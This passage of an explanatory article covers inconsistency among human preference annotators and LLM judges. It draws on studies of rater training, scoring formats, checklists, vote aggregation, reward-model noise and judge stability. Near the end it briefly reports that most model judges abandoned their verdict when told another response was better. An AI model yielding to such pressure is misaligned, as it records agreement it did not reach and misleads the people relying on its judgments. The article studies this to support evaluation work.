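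Clearer instructions can reduce reversals. For example, the rule "Always choose the response with fewer words" would bring self-agreement close to 100%, even on most near-ties. The harder problem is to reduce reversals without changing what the labels measure. *Observations on Annotations* (2020) lists repeated annotation by the same person as a way to find weaknesses in guidelines, which only makes sense if the guidelines affect consistency.

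### Before and after training

The best-known evidence comes from essay marking. Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, had eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters score essays from a pool of 60 before and after training for an English placement exam at UCLA. Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterwards, most raters were more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Cushing Weigle concluded that training does more to make a rater's scores predictable than to make different raters give identical scores.

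In this commonly reported finding, "consistency" means how closely a rater's scores match the scores that software predicts from the quality of each essay and the severity of the rater. It doesn't measure how often raters repeated their scores. A rater's scores will stray from the predictions if she wavers, but also if she always gives grammar more weight than her colleagues do, even if she would give every essay the same score again. Training that brought her weighting of grammar closer to theirs would improve her consistency figure without making her more likely to repeat her scores. The study therefore doesn't establish that training reduces reversals.

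Eckes, reviewing research on language exams, notes that differences in raters' severity survive training and can persist for three years. But these differences cancel out when raters compare two responses, which is fairly encouraging for a team that collects preference labels.

More recent projects report large gains in agreement between raters. For *SciEval* (2026), two science education researchers scored 29 lessons, discussed their disagreements in two meetings led by a senior colleague, and independently scored the same lessons again. Agreement rose from 60.6% to 89.7%, and kappa from 0.23 to 0.72. The researchers may have remembered some answers from the meetings, but they also agreed on 95% of scores in the full annotation that followed.

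The project measured only cross-rater agreement, but we can infer something about self-agreement because reversals set a minimum on disagreement. If the two coders worked independently, their average self-agreement after the meetings was at least about 90%. Before the meetings, it could have been anywhere from 61% to 100%. Had it been measured then at 80%, the later result would have shown that the coders had become more consistent. A team that knows its old reversal rate can use the same reasoning whenever agreement rises above the maximum that rate allowed.

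Comparing the coders' first and second scores wouldn't have shown whether self-agreement improved, because the meetings were meant to change the scores. Agreement rose by 29 points, so at least one coder must have changed a score in at least 29% of cases. A proper test would have raters label items twice under the old guidelines and twice under the new ones, which none of these studies did. Markiewicz and colleagues had annotators repeat their first 30 dialogues after two weeks of practice, but comparing the two rounds gives only one measure of self-agreement, so it can't show whether self-agreement rose or fell.

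The choice of items can also make agreement appear to improve. Teams often test a new rule on the pairs that raters disagreed on. In the invented dataset, if Marta and Joel relabelled only the pairs they had disagreed on, with no new rule, they would agree on 46% of them. The same effect probably explains part of the jump in agreement reported in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, because the texts that annotators rescored included some on which their first scores were far apart.

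In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested smaller changes to instructions. They gave different groups ten versions of the same instructions for rating offensiveness or naming an emotion. Eight of the 18 changes shifted people's answers significantly, when chance alone would produce about one. Replacing the labels had the largest effect in both tasks. Adding definitions shifted the offensiveness ratings but had no detectable effect in the emotion task. Each person saw only one version per task, so the experiment can't show whether any wording made individuals more consistent. But because wording can shift answers, a team that repeats items to measure reversals should keep the instructions identical, including the names of the labels.

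### Scales and comparisons

Changing the task might help where new instructions don't. A rater who thinks a translation deserves 3.5 out of 5 has to choose 3 or 4, and may choose differently next time. A continuous scale should remove that problem. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea with crowd workers who rated the fluency of translations. Each batch of 100 sentences included ten exact repeats, each 40 to 60 judgments after the original, and workers couldn't go back to earlier judgments.

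The continuous scale made almost no difference to self-agreement. When the researchers grouped its scores into five categories, the self-agreement kappa was 0.009 lower than on an ordinary five-point scale. With four categories, it was 0.023 higher.

The "dramatic improvements" that the paper reports came from removing workers who failed a test. The test compared how much each worker's scores differed between exact repeats with how much they differed between a translation and a deliberately damaged copy. Only 13.1% of workers passed the stricter version. Their repeated scores differed by 9.5 points out of 100 on average, compared with 14 for all workers. But workers passed partly by giving the repeats similar scores, so those who remained were bound to look consistent on the same repeats. The researchers would have needed new repeats to find out how much of the gain was real.

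Other changes to the task have coincided with much larger differences. *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, a later paper by Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, lists kappas for several tasks in the 2007 WMT campaign.

| Task | Cross-rater kappa | Self-agreement kappa | Instability share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking translations of a phrase | 0.54 | 0.74 | 57% |
| Ranking translations of a sentence | 0.37 | 0.62 | 60% |
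| Scoring how much of the meaning a translation keeps | 0.31 | 0.54 | 67% |

The 2013 paper gives lower kappas for the scores, 0.23 and 0.47, but the share is almost the same. Self-agreement was 0.20 higher for ranking phrases than for scoring meaning, but phrases are shorter than sentences, so some of the improvement probably came from the easier question. A team that needs to know which of two long answers is better can't switch to ranking phrases.

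Choosing between responses isn't always more reliable than scoring them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students do both with 720 pairs of assistant responses from Anthropic's public data. Two annotators agreed on 59% of direct choices among A, B and no preference, and on 54% of choices derived from their scores. Students' direct choices matched the choices derived from their own scores only 60% of the time, so changing the format altered the label almost as often as changing the annotator did.

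The question changed between formats, so this 60% isn't ordinary self-agreement. But if we treat one student working in two formats as two raters, the equation for the floor implies that self-agreement within a format averaged at least 60%.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that students tended to disagree on different pairs in the two formats, with a correlation of only 0.2 between the sizes of the disagreements. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the pair. But unstable labels would produce much of this mismatch even if the format stayed the same. If Marta and Joel labelled the invented dataset twice in the same format, the correlation between their disagreements in the two rounds would be only 0.30.

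*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found higher agreement between raters when they compared items than when they rated them. Fifteen experts rated Chinese paintings and then, after a two-day break, compared pairs of the same paintings. Cross-rater kappa was 0.373 for the comparisons and 0.306 for choices derived from the ratings, though familiarity with the paintings may have helped. When 30 pairs were shown again during the comparisons, the experts repeated between 78% and 93% of their choices. Two experts typically disagreed on roughly a third of pairs, so if the average expert was near the middle of that range, the instability share was a little over 40%. The true share could be higher, because some repeats may have come after only ten other pairs.

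### Checklists, marked errors and second looks

A checklist breaks a broad judgment into smaller ones. *LMUNIT* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 15 experienced annotators and 20 queries, each with two responses. One group chose the response they preferred. Another first assessed each response against a written five-point standard. The third group, before choosing, answered four to eight yes-or-no questions that four experienced annotators had written for each query.

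The published agreement rates of 71%, 80% and 86% seem to measure the average share of raters who sided with the majority, not how often two raters agreed. They match that share exactly, assuming five raters per group. When five raters choose between two responses, the share can't fall below 60%. The rate at which two raters agreed can be calculated from the published counts.

| | Free choice | Written standard | Checklist |
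|---|---|---|---|
| Queries where all five agreed | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Queries split four to one | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Queries split three to two | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Two raters agreed | 54% | 67% | 77% |
| Published kappa | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Raters who chose freely agreed barely more often than they would have by tossing coins. Agreement was 23 points higher with the checklist, with an interval of roughly 8 to 38 points counting only the variation between queries. The groups were small and made up of different raters, so some of the difference may come from who was in each.

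Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured only agreement between raters. Given the floor, self-agreement must have averaged at least 77% with the checklist, but it could have averaged anywhere from 54% up with free choice. The checklist may have made wavering raters more consistent, or it may have led raters with firm but different preferences to choose the same answers.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* comes closer to measuring individual consistency. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time or in two translations side by side. They also chose the better of two translations without marking errors.

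| Krippendorff's alpha between annotators | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors in two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

For German, seeing two translations together made little difference until annotators also marked the errors. When the same error appeared in two Chinese–English translations, annotators marked it the same way 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them side by side. For English–German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%. Some of the rise is explained by annotators being able to copy a mark from one side of the screen to the other. But consistency also rose by about 20 points between translations that hadn't shared a screen, so seeing comparisons may have given annotators a steadier idea of what counts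 as an error. There was no blind retest to confirm this.

Another option is to let raters correct their earlier work. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, translators reviewed existing error marks without knowing who had made them. They kept 81% to 83% of their own marks unchanged, compared with 62% to 67% of another person's. These aren't self-agreement rates, because the translators could see the earlier marks, and some people tend to accept what they are shown. When the researchers inserted false error marks, one translator left 79% of them in place.

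When the translators reviewed their own annotations, a quarter to a third of the errors marked in the final version were new. Much of their inconsistency may therefore come from overlooking errors, which a second look can fix without any new rule. Reviewing also raised agreement between separate groups of annotators on which translation was better, from about 53% to 57% for Chinese–English and from about 57% to 65% for English–German. To find out whether the reviewed labels are also more stable, a team would have to repeat both the annotation and the review later without showing the translators their earlier marks.

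### How to read a revision round

A team can see what a revision to its guidelines changed by measuring agreement between raters and self-agreement under each version. Suppose agreement between raters starts at 70% and self-agreement at 80%. The 10-point gap is the part of the disagreement that comes from differences between raters. The table shows three possible results of a revision.

| | Cross-rater agreement | Self-agreement | Gap |
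|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Only cross-rater agreement rises | 76% | 80% | 4 points |
| Both rise | 78% | 86% | 8 points |
| Only self-agreement rises | 70% | 88% | 18 points |

If only cross-rater agreement rises, the rule has brought raters' views closer together but hasn't made any of them more consistent. Another rule of the same kind can add at most four points.

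If both rise, as in the third row, six of the eight points come from fewer reversals and two from smaller differences between raters. The ceiling on agreement also rises from 80% to 86%, so a team that kept using its old reversal rate would stop trying to improve agreement too early.

In the last row, the raters have become more consistent with their own earlier labels, but their settled choices differ more than before. Measured only by cross-rater agreement, this would look like a failure. Perhaps Marta takes "brevity first" to mean the lower word count, while Joel takes it to mean no unnecessary content. Clarifying the rule could now raise cross-rater agreement by up to 18 points. The raters may also have settled on different shortcuts, so the team should check which features their choices follow before rewriting the instructions.

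These interpretations require new random pairs from the same source for each version, with the same raters and the same interval between viewings. Practice can also raise self-agreement, so it helps to keep some raters on the old version for another round. With 340 repeats per version, the margin of error on a change in self-agreement is nearly six points either way, so a rise from 80% to 86% would barely exceed it. The team would need about 610 repeats per version for an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

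### When to stop revising

Let S be the reversal rate and G the gap between self-agreement and cross-rater agreement. If a revision removes a fraction a of the gap and a fraction b of the reversals, then

gain in cross-rater agreement = aG + bS

The last revision gives an estimate of both fractions. When both rates rose in the example, the gap fell from 10 points to 8 and reversals fell from 20% to 14%, so a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. If the next revision works equally well, it will add 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 14 = 5.8 points. When only cross-rater agreement rose, a was 0.6 and b was zero, so the next revision would add 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points. These estimates are probably optimistic, since teams tend to write the most useful rules first. The team should stop when the expected gain is smaller than the least improvement worth the cost of retraining and relabelling. (The method doesn't work if the gap has grown,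 because the last revision then says nothing about how well a clarification would do.)

Sometimes a target is out of reach however good the next revision is. To check, the team can read a random sample of reversed pairs and estimate the fraction u that an acceptable rule could decide. The highest agreement it can hope for is then

current agreement + G + uS

The team stuck at 70% agreement wants a kappa of 0.6, which is 80% agreement. If its raters reverse 15% of their choices, the limit is 85%, and the team could reach its target by closing two thirds of the 15-point gap. If they reverse 25%, the limit is 75%, so closing the whole gap adds only five points, and the team must remove a fifth of the reversals to gain the other five. If a rule could decide only a tenth of the reversed pairs, the limit rises only to 70 + 5 + 2.5 = 77.5%, and the team should stop revising its instructions or choose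 a different target.

A plateau in cross-rater agreement is weak evidence on its own that the team should stop revising the instructions. If the team had measured each version on 200 new pairs, the difference between two versions would have a margin of error of about nine points. The revisions could therefore have raised true agreement by a useful amount or lowered it, even though measured agreement rose from 68% to 70% and then stayed there.

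### When a rule replaces the judgment

A rule can raise both kinds of agreement and still make the labels worse. Suppose a team wants to know whether users prefer a short response or a thorough one. For half of the prompts, 80% of users prefer the short response, and for the other half, 80% prefer the thorough one. Raters who have the same tastes as users and choose freely will agree with each other, and with a randomly chosen user, on 68% of pairs. If the guidelines tell raters always to choose the short response, they will agree with each other on every pair but with a randomly chosen user on only half.

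Checklists carry this risk too. In the *LMUNIT* experiment, raters chose the response that passed the most checks 89% of the time. The checks covered whether responses were accurate and supported by the retrieved documents. The checklist has worked if developers want responses with those qualities, but if they wanted to know which answer people find more useful, the higher agreement may mainly show that raters were counting the same checks.

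Narrowing the task can have a similar effect. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, alpha for the simpler version of the labels rose from 0.02 to 0.45 over three sets of texts. It rose most sharply when the team restricted the guidelines to controversial content. That restriction may have suited a study of political arguments, but it also gave annotators a narrower question to answer.

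A team can test a rule in its guidelines by setting aside a few hundred pairs and asking people who resemble its intended users, and who haven't read the guidelines, to pick the response they prefer. It then compares their choices with its raters' labels, with and without the rule. If the rule's raters agree more with each other but less with these users, the rule has probably replaced the judgment the team wanted to measure. For a safety policy or a factual standard, that may be the purpose of the guidelines. For a reward model meant to predict what people like, the team should drop the rule or limit it to the prompts where users agree with it.

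## Labels and reward models when raters remain inconsistent

A team that has stopped revising its guidelines can still make its labels more reliable by combining several votes for each pair. Raters' inconsistency limits how often two single labels match, but combined labels can match more often than that.

Suppose every rater picks response A with probability 0.8. Two single labels match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The majority of three labels is A with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so two such majorities match 0.896² + 0.104² = 81% of the time.

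| Chance of picking A | Two single labels match | Two majorities of three | Two majorities of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 81% | 89% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 54% | 57% |

Extra votes barely improve agreement on near-ties. If raters pick A 60% of the time, two majority labels will agree 80% of the time only if each is based on about 35 votes. A team can save money by collecting extra votes only on pairs where they might change the majority label, but it should expect the labels on some pairs to stay close to random.

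### The same rater again or someone new

Extra labels from one rater average out her wavering. Labels from different raters also average out their settled differences, so they are usually worth more. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much more. If two raters' labels have a correlation of ρ, the vote share among k different raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the correlation between the vote shares of two separately recruited groups of k people, a quantity sometimes called k-rater reliability. If each group is instead one person asked k times, and her own labels have a correlation of s, the reliability is

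kρ / (1 + (k − 1)s)

For forced choices in shuffled order, kappa can replace both correlations. Suppose a large pool of raters resembles Marta and Joel, with a cross-rater kappa of 0.32 and a self-agreement kappa of 0.52.

| Labels per pair | From different raters | From one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.62 |

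Single labels from four people (reliability 0.65) are more reliable than any number of labels from one person. In general, unlimited labels from one rater are as reliable as single labels from 1 / (1 − instability share) raters. That is about 3.5 raters when the share is 71% and two when it is 50%.

The instability share also gives the value of a second label from the same rater relative to one from a new rater. Averaging two labels from one rater removes half of the variance due to wavering, while averaging labels from two raters removes half of all the variance between labels. The first reduction divided by the second is the instability share. So if the share is 71%, asking the same rater again is better value only if it costs less than 71% of what a new rater's label costs.

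Edward Vul and Harold Pashler measured this ratio in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), using factual questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. A second guess from the same person helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess if it came immediately, and about a third as much if it came three weeks later. Preferences may behave differently from factual guesses, but a delay should help with them too, because a rater who remembers her first answer adds little by repeating it.

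Asking the same rater to label an item again makes sense when few people are qualified to judge, or when the team wants to know what one user likes. A team that has run a repeated-item check should keep both answers, since it has already paid for them.

A team with a fixed budget can collect more votes on each pair or label more pairs. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, simulated this choice with nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments. They compared studies in which one translator rated each item with studies that had half as many documents and two translators per item. They measured the chance that a repeat study would rank the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. They recommend one rating per item, because adding items averages out differences between items as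 well as between raters. They warn that other tasks may have different sources of noise, and their advice concerns rankings of whole systems, where errors on individual items can cancel out. A team that needs the right label on each pair in a test set has more reason to pay for several votes.

### When people hold opposed views

On the contested pairs in the invented dataset, Marta picks A 90% of the time and Joel picks it 20% of the time. Their single labels match on 26% of these pairs. If each of them labels every pair three times and the team uses each rater's majority label, they match on only 13%, because voting reduces the chance reversals that sometimes made them agree. Over the whole dataset, their self-agreement rises from 76% to 83%, but their agreement with each other rises only from 66% to 68%.

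A larger panel can produce a more reproducible label without resolving the disagreement among raters. Suppose 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. A random panel of five chooses A by majority vote 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so 98% of the time.

If repeated labels show that raters hold stable, opposing views, collecting more votes would only measure the size of each group more precisely. The developer has to decide whose preference the assistant should follow, or let it give different users different answers.

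### How often a model can match a rater

A reward model can match a rater's labels more often than the rater's own labels match each other. Suppose Joel picks response A over response B 80% of the times he sees the pair. A model that always predicts A will match 80% of his labels, but two of his own labels will match only 68% of the time, because either one could be B.

The best possible accuracy follows from self-agreement. The model does best by always predicting the rater's more common choice on a pair, so it is wrong only as often as her flip rate, the quantity estimated in the disagreement deconvolution. On a pair with self-agreement s, its best accuracy m is one minus that flip rate:

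m = ½(1 + √(2s − 1))

If every pair is equally difficult, a model can reach this accuracy on the whole dataset, with average self-agreement S in place of s. At S = 0.68, that is ½(1 + √0.36) = 80%. If the pairs differ in difficulty, the limit is lower, because the curve bends downwards. It is lowest when the rater is completely settled on some pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. With 36% settled and 64% coin tosses, self-agreement is 0.36 + 0.32 = 68%. The model's best accuracy is also 68%, since nobody can predict the tosses. So

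S ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ ½(1 + √(2S − 1))

In the invented dataset, Marta repeats 77% of her choices, and a perfect model of her would match 83.5% of them.

An ordinary reward model makes the same prediction regardless of who labelled the pair, so stable disagreements between raters also lower its limit. For labels from a large pool of raters, the same formula gives the limit when cross-rater agreement replaces S. The team stuck at 70% agreement has a limit between 70% and 82%. A reward model that matches 75% of that team's individual labels could therefore be at its limit or as much as seven points below it.

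Collecting several votes per test pair makes a reward model's remaining errors easier to see, although it doesn't improve the model. If raters choose the more popular response in each pair 80% of the time, the best possible accuracy is 80% against single labels and about 90% against the majority of three votes.

### Ties, soft labels and strong preferences

Majority labels suit a test set better than a training set. A two-to-one vote and a unanimous one both become "chosen" and "rejected", so the model loses the information that one pair was closer. A soft label keeps it by recording the share t of votes for A. If P is the model's predicted probability that people prefer A, training minimises

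loss = −t log P − (1 − t) log(1 − P)

The loss is smallest when P, the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A, equals t, the share of the three votes that went to A. Training on the three votes separately gives the same average loss, so a developer who keeps every vote needs no special method. If raters choose A with probability 0.8, training on single votes produces an average score gap of 1.39 between the two responses. Training on majorities of three produces a gap of 2.15, which overstates how much people prefer A.

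A reward model can therefore learn the right probability from many similar pairs despite random reversals, even with one label per pair. The reversals do increase the number of labels it needs.

A tie can enter training as a soft label of 50%, which pulls the reward model's scores for the two responses together. Dropping the pair would discard the evidence that people find the responses equally good. But a tie option gives raters a way to avoid hard comparisons, and if they choose it to save effort when one response is better, the model is trained to score the two equally.

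If raters grade the strength of their preferences, repeated comparisons can supply the soft labels. Suppose raters choose the same response again 90% of the time after a strong preference and 65% of the time after a slight one. These rates estimate the chance that the same rater would choose that response on another viewing, so the team can use 0.90 and 0.65 as values of t. To represent the whole pool, the team should instead use the rate at which other raters chose the same response.

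This seems better than keeping only the strong preferences. In the memory retest, people repeated more of their strong choices than their slight ones (74% against 59%), but that gap could be due to chance. Discarding slight preferences also removes close pairs from the training data, and a developer needs the reward model to judge those pairs well if it will be used to choose among several answers from one assistant. If the developer filters the test set the same way, accuracy will rise because the test is easier.

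Noise-tolerant losses try to correct for wrong labels during training. A simple version assumes that a fraction f of labels are flipped and fits the labels with

(1 − f)P + f(1 − P)

in place of P. If raters always prefer A but click the wrong button 20% of the time, setting f = 0.2 correctly recovers P = 1. If they really do lean 80% towards A, the same correction also gives P = 1 and turns a moderate preference into certainty. Both groups repeat 68% of their choices, so self-agreement on the pair can't show which one the team has. Reversals on obvious pairs are a better guide to f, since there is little else to cause them. Wu notes that the more elaborate methods, too, assume that the pattern of errors can be identified.

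### An experiment with flipped labels

To test how much wrong labels harm reward models, Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion) as reward models on Anthropic's public preference data, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Before training, Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" on a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs and left the test pairs unchanged.

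Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved DeBERTa's average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, and flipping 32.6% halved Gemma's. Accuracy changed much less, falling by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% flipped, the labels contain no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points to chance.

Wu concludes that developers who watch only accuracy won't notice the damage. The warning is fair, but a smaller score gap isn't always damage. On a pair where people prefer A 80% of the time, flipping 22% of the labels reduces A's share to two thirds. A model that fits those labels perfectly will have half the score gap it would have had without the flips, but it will still rank A first.

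Other results suggested that flipped labels did harm. The DeBERTa model trained with 10% of labels flipped ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the clean model, and with 30% flipped, this rose to 20%. (Two clean models would also differ on some pairs, because training involves chance.) Wu then had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the clean reward model. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were flipped, and disappeared at 50%. Even so, every corrupted model gave its own selections higher scores as it had more responses to choose from. Because the clean model supplied the scores, the experiment measures how far the corrupted models departed from it, not which responses people would prefer.

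A team can compare these flip rates with its own reversal rate. If raters would otherwise always repeat their labels, randomly flipping 16.3% of labels makes two labels from one rater on the same pair differ 27% of the time, and flipping 32.6% makes them differ 44% of the time. The comparison is rough because Wu added the flips to data that already contained errors, and because real reversals are concentrated in close pairs.

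To test close pairs separately, Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, and then on the 30% with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly eliminated the score gap in both models, while flipping the clear pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model after the flips to close pairs, compared with 23% after the flips to clear pairs.

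Wu reversed every label in the selected group, which teaches the model the opposite of what raters chose. A rater who chooses at random reverses only about half of them, and the errors largely cancel. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary inconsistency on near-ties is especially harmful. It more closely resembles what happens when raters share a bias that decides close pairs, such as always favouring the longer response.

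Wu shows that statistical tests can detect flipped labels even when only 10% of labels are flipped, but the tests require either several trained models or a reference model known to be clean. A repeated-item check requires neither, though it will miss a bias that raters apply consistently.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

Excluding inconsistent raters can change the labels as well as make them more stable. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave higher harm ratings on average, so a developer who kept only them would train a stricter model.

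The filter compared ratings of different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than repeated ratings of the same prompt. For each annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings drawn at random. Similar ratings within a theme count as consistent, so someone who carefully distinguishes serious privacy violations from trivial ones can count as inconsistent, even if they would repeat every rating exactly a month later.

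The 18.6% may also combine the results of two filters. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when the researchers sampled only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they sampled only from the less consistent half. Together, these 28 changes equal 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. If the published figure is this sum, keeping only the more consistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts. Some of those changes would occur with any random half of the annotators, because a few votes can change the verdict on a prompt near the threshold.

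Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits did little to explain which annotators were inconsistent. This is some reassurance that filtering them out won't exclude one group unnoticed, although the analysis covered 97 annotators and could have missed small effects. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

A filter based on real repeats would be safer if each rater had enough of them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20. Suppose a team gives each rater 20 repeats and drops anyone who repeats their first answer fewer than 14 times. A rater with a true self-agreement of 80% would fail 9% of the time, and one at 60% would pass 25% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that, for a task with five raters and 10,000 labels, 5% extra labels would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. That would provide 100 repeats per rater, enough to make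 both kinds of mistake rare.

Dropping inconsistent raters makes most sense when they also get obvious pairs wrong. Raters who reverse their labels only on close pairs may be accurately reporting a near-tie. Perfect consistency can also come from choosing the longer response every time.

### Model judges

Replacing human raters with an AI model removes some of the inconsistency. How much depends on the model, its settings and how close in quality the two responses in each pair are.

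Model judges can change their verdicts on identical comparisons even when developers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same comparisons at this setting. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed on as few as 0.13% of verdicts, and two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on as many as 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on about an eighth of comparisons, and on those, two runs differed about 40% of the time. No tested model went from beating the baseline overall to losing to it, because the changes averaged out over hundreds of prompts. The baselines were old versions of GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were probably easy.

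Judges reverse themselves more often on close pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 closely matched pairs 50 times each, at the default temperature and with the responses in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Yagubyan takes this to mean that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun, but the rate is between about 14% and 24%, because either run can depart from the majority. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run verdict.

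Voting can help model judges as well as human raters. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three open-weight models whether summaries were consistent with their source articles.

| Judge | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three runs | Randomness turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

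Turning off the randomness made each LLM judge repeat its answers but did not make them more accurate. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) calls this "fixed randomness" because an arbitrary answer is still arbitrary when it is repeated.

A judge can also be consistently wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. Among the 16 judges run repeatedly, average test-retest reliability was 0.943 on ordinary chat comparisons and 0.911 on a harder set with objectively correct answers. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability on the chat comparisons, 0.992, but also the strongest preference for one position, about 19 percentage points away from an even split, compared with less than half a point for Claude Opus 4.6.

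Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for this fault in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by showing judges each pair in both orders and counting how often the two verdicts differed. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People were inconsistent on 33% of complex ones, close to the 32% in the memory retest, and both figures count changes to or from a tie. Having a judge write its own criteria before comparing reduced its inconsistency by about 16%.

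Position bias has since become less of a problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in the five 2026 language-model judges it tested, but all five showed a verbosity bias. Norman and colleagues had found almost no correlation between length and verdicts, so whether a study finds a verbosity bias seems to depend on how it tests for one. Some changes of tone in a response flipped almost every judge's verdict, and a majority vote among different models can't correct an error that they share.

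Scoring repeatedly with the same model doesn't remove its bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that models gave precise scores that were too high or too low in ways specific to each model, and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that models scoring conversations had self-agreement kappas of 0.886 to 0.969, but kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 with human raters. Using the lowest self-agreement and the highest agreement with humans, the model's inconsistency accounts for at most (0.114 / 2) / 0.25, or about 23%, of the disagreement. The rest comes from the human raters' own inconsistency and from stable differences between them and the model.

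A judge's verdict can also change under pressure. Wu had models choose a response, then told them the other was much better and they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median model gave in 91% of the time. A pipeline that shows a judge someone else's opinion may record agreement that the judge wouldn't have reached alone.

If a rater repeats 68% of her choices, even a perfectly consistent judge can match at most 80% of them. A team can still use a judge's inconsistency to decide which pairs need human attention. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order left their verdict unchanged, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed their verdict. All of these pairs had correct answers that a careful person could check. But if a judge changes its verdict because two responses are equally good, human raters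 will probably be inconsistent too, and a tie is the better label.
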